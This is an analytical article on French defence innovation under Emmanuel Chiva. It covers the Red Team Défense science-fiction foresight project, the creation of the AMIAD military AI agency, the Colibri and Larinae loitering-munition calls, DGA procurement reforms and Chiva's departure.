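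*La Red Team Défense* (Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022) explains that the ministry has to plan decades ahead because weapons take so long to design, yet predictions about the future are very often wrong. The ministry's own forecasters start from known trends and military needs, while the science-fiction writers were to start elsewhere and so challenge plans that had come to look too safe.

The writers worked with scientists from PSL and with military specialists. They imagined a society and its conflicts as well as its weapons, and the forces could then consider how to respond. The writers were trying to describe futures the ministry would want to prevent. The agency intended to use the results when setting its research priorities. Some of the work was classified, and PSL published a version of the rest.

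The first scenarios, which the organisers called season 0, were *P-Nation* and *Barbaresques 3.0*. Two more followed on 8 July 2021 (Université PSL, *Red Team Défense*, 2021). Contributors to the published volume include the political scientist Virginie Tournay and the novelists Laurent Genefort and Romain Lucazeau (*Chronique d'une mort culturelle annoncée*). In its title scenario, people no longer agree on what is true. An army would struggle to operate because the population it was protecting could not agree on what it had done and might not support it.

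The other scenario of that season, *La Sublime Porte s'ouvre à nouveau*, is more obviously military. As summarised by The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, drones improve and missiles get faster until anything in the open in a war zone can be destroyed almost at once. Armies and populations therefore withdraw into "hyper-fortresses" with several layers of protection. These work so well that no one can physically attack a target any more, and wars freeze. The writers then asked how anyone would end such a war, and where the fortresses would get the enormous amount of energy they need.

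The weapons in this story would not have surprised the agency. In 2020 the ministry was already setting aside an extra €45 million a year for new subjects, and it named quantum technology, defence against drones, very high-speed weapons and energy. Three of those four are in the scenario. The writers' useful contribution was to imagine what happens if both sides' defences succeed, which a staff officer planning a faster missile has little reason to ask. Their answer, a war that nobody can finish, is a political problem as much as a technical one.

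In a statement that Université PSL (2022) published with the second season, Chiva said of the Red Team, "Ce n'est pas un gadget" ("It is not a gadget"). This answered the obvious objection that the project was publicity. He wanted the writers to surprise the ministry with societies it had not thought of, unexpected kinds of army and weapons that did not exist.

He may well have been right, but outsiders can't easily check. A classified scenario could have changed a research programme without anyone outside the ministry knowing, and it is hard to find a public example of a decision that came from the Red Team. Those who wrote about the project in most detail were often close to it. Roussié was a research engineer on it, Denis-Rémis was a vice-president of PSL, and Colas worked at the AID. The project did bring publicity. According to the ministère des Armées' *Menaces du futur* (2023), when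 the third season ended in June 2023, the organisers presented it at an evening at the Banque de France, which Chiva attended as armaments chief. The two subjects were conflict in space and a world in which anyone could acquire a skill immediately.

A bad scenario at least wastes only some time, not the billions that a bad forecast can waste in a weapons programme. The ministry evidently still saw some value in the exercise, since it set up a successor to the Red Team, called RADAR.

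### A separate agency for AI

The ministry was less satisfied with how it had organised AI, and on 1 May 2024 it created a separate agency, AMIAD, under the minister. According to AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*, its first director, Rondepierre, had started his career at the DGA and helped with the national AI strategy of 2018. He had then worked for Google DeepMind.

Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that the ministry had about 400 uses for AI when he arrived. He said the earlier strategy had produced several successes, but by 2024 the ministry needed to get the technology into service faster. For decades it had bought its expertise from outside. Rondepierre thought this no longer worked for software, because an organisation needs people who can build AI products to be competent in AI. Much of the ministry's data was also too secret to give to a contractor, and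 the state needed its own skills for nuclear deterrence.

AMIAD therefore writes software itself when industry cannot supply the right product at the right price and in time. It began with about fifty experts from existing ministry teams and had 105 staff by January 2025. By then it had delivered a chatbot for the ministry, worked with the army on counter-drone equipment, including a gun with AI-assisted aiming, and formed a partnership with the French company Mistral AI.

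Rondepierre had an interest in showing that his agency was needed, but the difference in scale supports him. The AID's cell had about ten people, whose task was to coordinate, so they can hardly be blamed for not building products. The fault, if there was one, lay in the 2019 plan, which assumed that a small team could spread AI through the ministry's existing programmes with little authority over them.

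The new agency still faces some of that difficulty. The minister had announced €1.8 billion for AI, but much of the money stayed with the DGA's programmes, and Rondepierre said he sometimes met reluctance there. He also depended on foreign hardware. Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise were supplying the ministry's new AI supercomputer, and Rondepierre acknowledged he had to buy Nvidia's processors because there was hardly any alternative.

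In its later *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, the ethics committee says AMIAD's purpose is sovereign control of AI technology. For now, that control extends more to software and people than to chips.

AMIAD was due to reach 300 experts in 2026. Rondepierre said in January 2025 that the ministry planned to consider, from the end of 2026, how to bring AMIAD into a new digital commissariat that would also include the ministry's networks and computing services. He expected to keep reporting to the minister and welcomed the move because someone else would manage the servers.

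## The 2022 appointment as armaments chief

President Emmanuel Macron appointed Chiva armaments chief on the proposal of Sébastien Lecornu, the armed forces minister, and the ministry announced the appointment on 29 July 2022. As head of the DGA, Chiva oversaw the Defence Innovation Agency, which he had just left. He had been in the post for nearly two years when the ministry created AMIAD.

Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier. In June Macron had called for a "war economy", meaning an arms industry that could quickly raise production if a major war came. According to the ministère des Armées' press release *Nominations à la Direction Générale de l'Armement* (2022), the choice of Chiva showed how much innovation and technology would count in this effort. Lecornu expected Chiva to make proposals soon on production and secure supplies, and this work would then feed into the military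 budget law for 2024–2030.

### A civilian and an armaments engineer

Chiva's predecessor, Joël Barre, was an armaments engineer, one of the military engineers who fill the DGA's senior posts. Chiva was a civilian from the simulation business. The journalist Pierre Tran notes in *A New Head for the French Armaments Directorate* (2025) that the armaments chief nevertheless ranks as a five-star general.

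The ministry made Thierry Carlier Chiva's deputy. Carlier had joined the DGA in 1991, led work on an air-launched nuclear missile and run the directorate's international development since 2018. Only Carlier had managed weapons programmes, although the ministry praised both men's knowledge of them in its press release.

B2's *Directorate General of Armaments (DGA), the staff of an institution*, a set of profiles from March 2023, calls Chiva "atypical" and Carlier "a pure product of the house". According to B2, they were paired so that Chiva could modernise the DGA while Carlier got the message across to the staff and spotted what an outsider might overlook, such as the effect on engineers' careers. Chiva said that Carlier would concentrate on running operations. The other managers B2 profiled were armaments engineers too, and two of them had been Barre's chiefs of staff.

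Chiva first appeared before the National Assembly's defence committee in his new post on 11 October 2022. The committee welcomed him warmly, according to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Emmanuel Chiva, délégué général pour l'armement* (2022). Its chairman, Thomas Gassilloud, said that French weapons did not always match what the forces needed, and hoped that Chiva, with his entrepreneur's instincts, could bring the two closer. Jean-Louis Thiériot, a conservative deputy, praised Chiva's energy at the AID.

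Aurélien Saintoul, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, was more suspicious. He asked whether the job held by Ludovic Chaker, one of Chiva's new deputies, had existed before Chaker arrived, and whether Chaker was qualified for it. Chaker had been an adviser to Macron, and parts of the press had suggested that the job was fictitious.

Chiva denied this. He said he had dropped the post of deputy for modernisation because he meant to lead the changes himself, and had created one for strategic anticipation. Chaker was a China specialist who had worked with the AID on the Red Team and on Myriade, a project about the manipulation of opinion. Chiva said he had chosen him for that work and not because he knew the president. This was a reasonable answer about Chaker's experience, but Chiva had also confirmed that the post was new.

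Chiva told the deputies that he would "transform" the DGA, not "reform" it, saying that one reforms an organisation that does not work. He also wanted its engineers to keep their military status, and admitted that this might sound odd from a civilian.

### Colibri and Larinae

One project that started under Chiva at the AID continued under him at the DGA. On 12 May 2022 a ministry spokesman presented two calls for cheap attack drones, Colibri and Larinae. Fiorenza (2022), writing in Janes, compared the drones to the Switchblades the United States had sent to Ukraine. The ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2022*, the AID's annual report, confirms the May launch.

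Both calls were for loitering munitions, which are small explosive drones that can circle while an operator looks for a target and that destroy themselves when they attack it.

| | Colibri | Larinae |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 5 km | 50 km |
| Time over the area | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Target | light targets | armoured vehicles |
| First demonstration | within 12 months | within 18 months |
| Proposals received | 19 | 16 |
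| Projects chosen | 2 | 2 |

The weapons also had to be cheap and easy to learn. Beyond that, the AID and the DGA described the effect they wanted and left the design to the companies. Chiva told the committee on 30 November that a thousand pages of technical clauses made sense for a nuclear submarine but not for these weapons (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Emmanuel Chiva, délégué général pour l'armement*, 2022, the minutes of his second hearing). He also said that Colibri was meant to stop armoured vehicles. By the following March the ministry was speaking of light targets, without explaining the difference.

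The ministry named the Colibri winners on 21 March 2023 in *Deux consortiums retenus dans le cadre de l'appel à projets COLIBRI*. The missile maker MBDA and the drone company Novadem proposed a rotor-driven munition that an infantryman could steer between buildings. Nexter, a maker of armoured vehicles and guns, worked with a French drone firm to adapt a fixed-wing surveillance drone that could stay up longer over open country.

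MBDA and Nexter also each led one of the two Larinae teams. MBDA's design was a drone of about ten kilograms with folding wings, which Shephard Media's *MBDA team picked for France's Larinae loitering munition project* identifies as Mutant. Nexter's subsidiary Arrowtech worked with EOS Technologie and Traak on a drone of similar weight that took off vertically, flew for three hours and could operate without GPS, according to Airforce Technology. The AID gave the Nexter team its contract on 16 June 2023, as Fiorenza reported in *France awards Larinae loitering munition development contract*.

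The open wording led to four quite different aircraft from two short lists of requirements, but it did less to bring in new suppliers. Although Chiva had said that small firms had plenty of creativity, the same two large contractors took a leading part in all four projects, with smaller companies as their partners.

Choosing the Colibri winners took ten months and signing the Larinae contract with Nexter's team took thirteen, which was faster than the ministry's usual pace. The companies planned their first demonstrations for the end of 2023 (Colibri) and the end of 2024 (Nexter's Larinae team). Those dates fit the promised twelve and eighteen months if the count starts when the winners were chosen. If it starts at the launch in May 2022, Colibri would be about seven months late and Larinae about a year late.

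The contracts paid for demonstrators, and the ministry described the Colibri projects as preparation for buying such weapons later. So in June 2023, more than a year after the launch, the forces had nothing usable from either call. In October 2025 Chiva promised a considerable effort on loitering munitions of every range in the orders for 2026 and 2027, but did not say how much would go to the four designs. The AID was by then working on another design, Fronde, which the pilot steers through the drone's camera.

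### Risk, requirements and the Impulsion plan

Chiva wanted the DGA to use the same approach elsewhere. In Opexnews' *Si nous ratons un virage technologique, il sera difficile de le rattraper*, an interview from his first year in the post, he said that the ministry had to place bets quickly and tolerate more failure. Soldiers took risks every day, he pointed out, while the services that equipped them often did not. He thought it better to back a company or a technology very early than to wait for something perfect. (He made an exception for buying shares in start-ups, where he still wanted the state to wait.)

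He had recommended much the same to the senators in 2019, but as armaments chief he also had to answer for accidents. At the October hearing, the deputy Steve Chailloux asked about the Patroller, a Safran drone weighing nearly a tonne and a half. One had crashed near Istres on a test flight in December 2019, delaying the programme by two years. Chiva replied that he was willing to relax the rules for trials over a test range, but that manufacturers could not take over the DGA's job of approving what the forces would fly.

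He expected the larger savings to come from less demanding requirements. In November he told the deputies about an unnamed weapon system that worked perfectly down to −35°C. It would cost 30% less to produce if the forces could accept weaker performance below −25°C. He also thought some programmes could cut their paperwork by 20%.

Some of these choices are harder than relaxing a cold-weather requirement by a few degrees. Munitions makers can add protection to stop a shell from exploding when dropped. Chiva considered this essential on ships, but asked whether an army in a very intense war would prefer occasional accidents to having no shells. He said it was not for him to answer, and that the DGA and the forces had to share the risk. This is fair, but it means the armaments chief could not simplify much on his own authority.

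The wider reorganisation was called Impulsion DGA. Chiva wanted engineers to spend time in the forces and in industry and to have a proper job when they returned, which he said did not always happen. In exchange, officers and NCOs would work at the DGA. The service that dealt with industry was to become a full directorate. The technical director, Cécile Sellier, led the changes. B2 expected the new structure to become official in September 2023, and Tran dates the reorganisation's launch to March 2024.

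As armaments chief, Chiva also had to deal with the problem of scaling up innovation projects. Thiériot told him in November 2022 that people in the forces still complained about it, and cited anti-drone equipment from two French companies, MC2 Technologies and CILAS. Chiva answered that the ministry now had money set aside for this, all of it spent that year, and a committee in which the AID, the DGA and the armed forces staff jointly chose which projects to take further.

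### Buying faster

The war severely tested these methods because the forces wanted equipment immediately. Chiva described the results on 22 October 2025, at one of his last hearings as armaments chief (Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Emmanuel Chiva* (2025)).

The DGA and the armed forces staff had set up a "reactive acquisition force" for purchases where delivery time mattered most. It had forty cases open and had signed some contracts in under a month. Its purchases included long-endurance drifting sea drones, decoy vehicles and detectors that warn infantry of satellite navigation jamming. Under a "drone pact" with industry, the DGA could buy the aircraft off the shelf and concentrate on common interfaces and jam-resistant radio links. The DGA was also simplifying the document in which the ministry states its needs so that, as with Colibri, the ministry would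 describe the effect it wanted and companies would propose the solution.

Chiva said that the number of weapons programmes and operations had grown by 50% in five years, from 167 to more than 200. An increase from 167 to 200 is about 20%, and a 50% increase would have brought the number to around 250. He also said that annual orders had tripled from €13 billion in 2020 to €44 billion, but the second figure was a target for 2025. With ten weeks of that year left, the DGA had committed €12.9 billion, and about half the target depended on two contracts, one for an aircraft carrier and one for new ballistic-missile submarines.

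Several deputies doubted that buying had become much easier. Isabelle Santiago, who reported on the army's budget, said that procedures were still very rigid and kept small firms' inventions from reaching the forces quickly. Chiva agreed that the ministry had to be more agile, but thought a change of mindset could achieve a lot without a change in procurement law. He said that about 80% of the DGA's contracts still went to the large contractors and 20% directly to small and mid-sized companies.

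The forty cases are evidence that the DGA could work quickly when it chose to. But they are a small part of its work, and the purchases Chiva listed were mostly simple equipment, for which he had always said lighter procedures would be enough.

### Departure and Onera

Less than three weeks later, on 7 November 2025, La Tribune broke the news that he was leaving. The cabinet approved Patrick Pailloux as his successor on 10 November, and Pailloux took over on 17 November. Pailloux had run the technology department of the DGSE, the foreign intelligence service, and before that the national cybersecurity agency. He was chief of staff to the new armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, and had done the same job for Lecornu, who was by then prime minister.

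Tran collected several explanations for Chiva's departure. According to press reports, he had annoyed the large contractors by demanding faster production, and DGA staff by trying to rejuvenate the directorate and appointing younger people. One unnamed source thought industry had probably made clear that it wanted a change. An unnamed defence analyst said people had been talking about Chiva's departure since the start of the year, and described a job under constant pressure to deliver weapons without knowing whether the money would arrive on time. Pailloux was reportedly looking for a senior post. Chiva gave no reason in his farewell note, where he wrote that he was proud of the path taken.

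Saintoul, who had questioned the Chaker appointment three years earlier, asked the reason for Chiva's departure in a written question of 18 November, *Changement de direction à la DGA* (Saintoul, 2025). He called the departure a "véritable limogeage" (a real sacking), and noted that Chiva had served a little over three years, while his two predecessors had served eight and five, and that major projects at the DGA were unfinished. The government's reply of 13 January 2026 gave the date of Pailloux's appointment and praised Chiva's work on transforming the DGA and supporting industry, but did not explain why he had left.

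Chiva became chairman and chief executive of Onera on 18 March 2026. In *France Appoints New Onera Boss Emmanuel Chiva*, Dubois links the appointment to Onera's renewed focus on defence. Chiva already knew Onera and its staffing problems from his years at the AID.

### The AID after Chiva

Chiva's deputy, Patrick Aufort, took over the AID in 2022, at first as interim director. Aufort was an armaments engineer who had worked on surveillance and maritime patrol aircraft. Unlike Chiva, who came to the DGA as an outsider, he was a career insider running the agency that was supposed to open it up.

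The agency's funds reached €1 billion in 2022, as the government had planned when it created the AID. Aufort wrote in that year's report that the agency had nearly met the challenge of scaling up, having supported 17 projects as far as a first deployment. Theatrum Belli put the number at 18 in 2025. The agency took on more than 170 projects to adapt mainly civilian technology in 2022 and slightly fewer in 2025, so roughly one project reached the forces for every nine or ten it started.

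It committed €1.173 billion in 2025. Nuclear deterrence received €305 million, twice as much as in 2019, and its share of the total rose from 17% to 26%. Funding for aeronautics and missiles fell by about a fifth, to €244 million. The two budget lines for cross-cutting technologies and for research and finding innovations totalled €276 million. That is well above the nearest equivalent in 2019, but the comparison is rough because the headings have changed.

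The single entry point received more than 300 outside proposals, 60% more than in 2024. The scouting cell identified over 590 promising start-ups and interviewed 91.

Participatory innovation, by contrast, shrank from about sixty staff projects a year before the AID existed to around thirty in 2022 and 20 in 2025. The 20 projects in 2025 were worth €1.95 million in total. Some of this work may have moved elsewhere, since the navy's own network of laboratories financed nearly a hundred projects in 2025. But at the AID itself, the senators' worry about staff inventions seems to have been justified.
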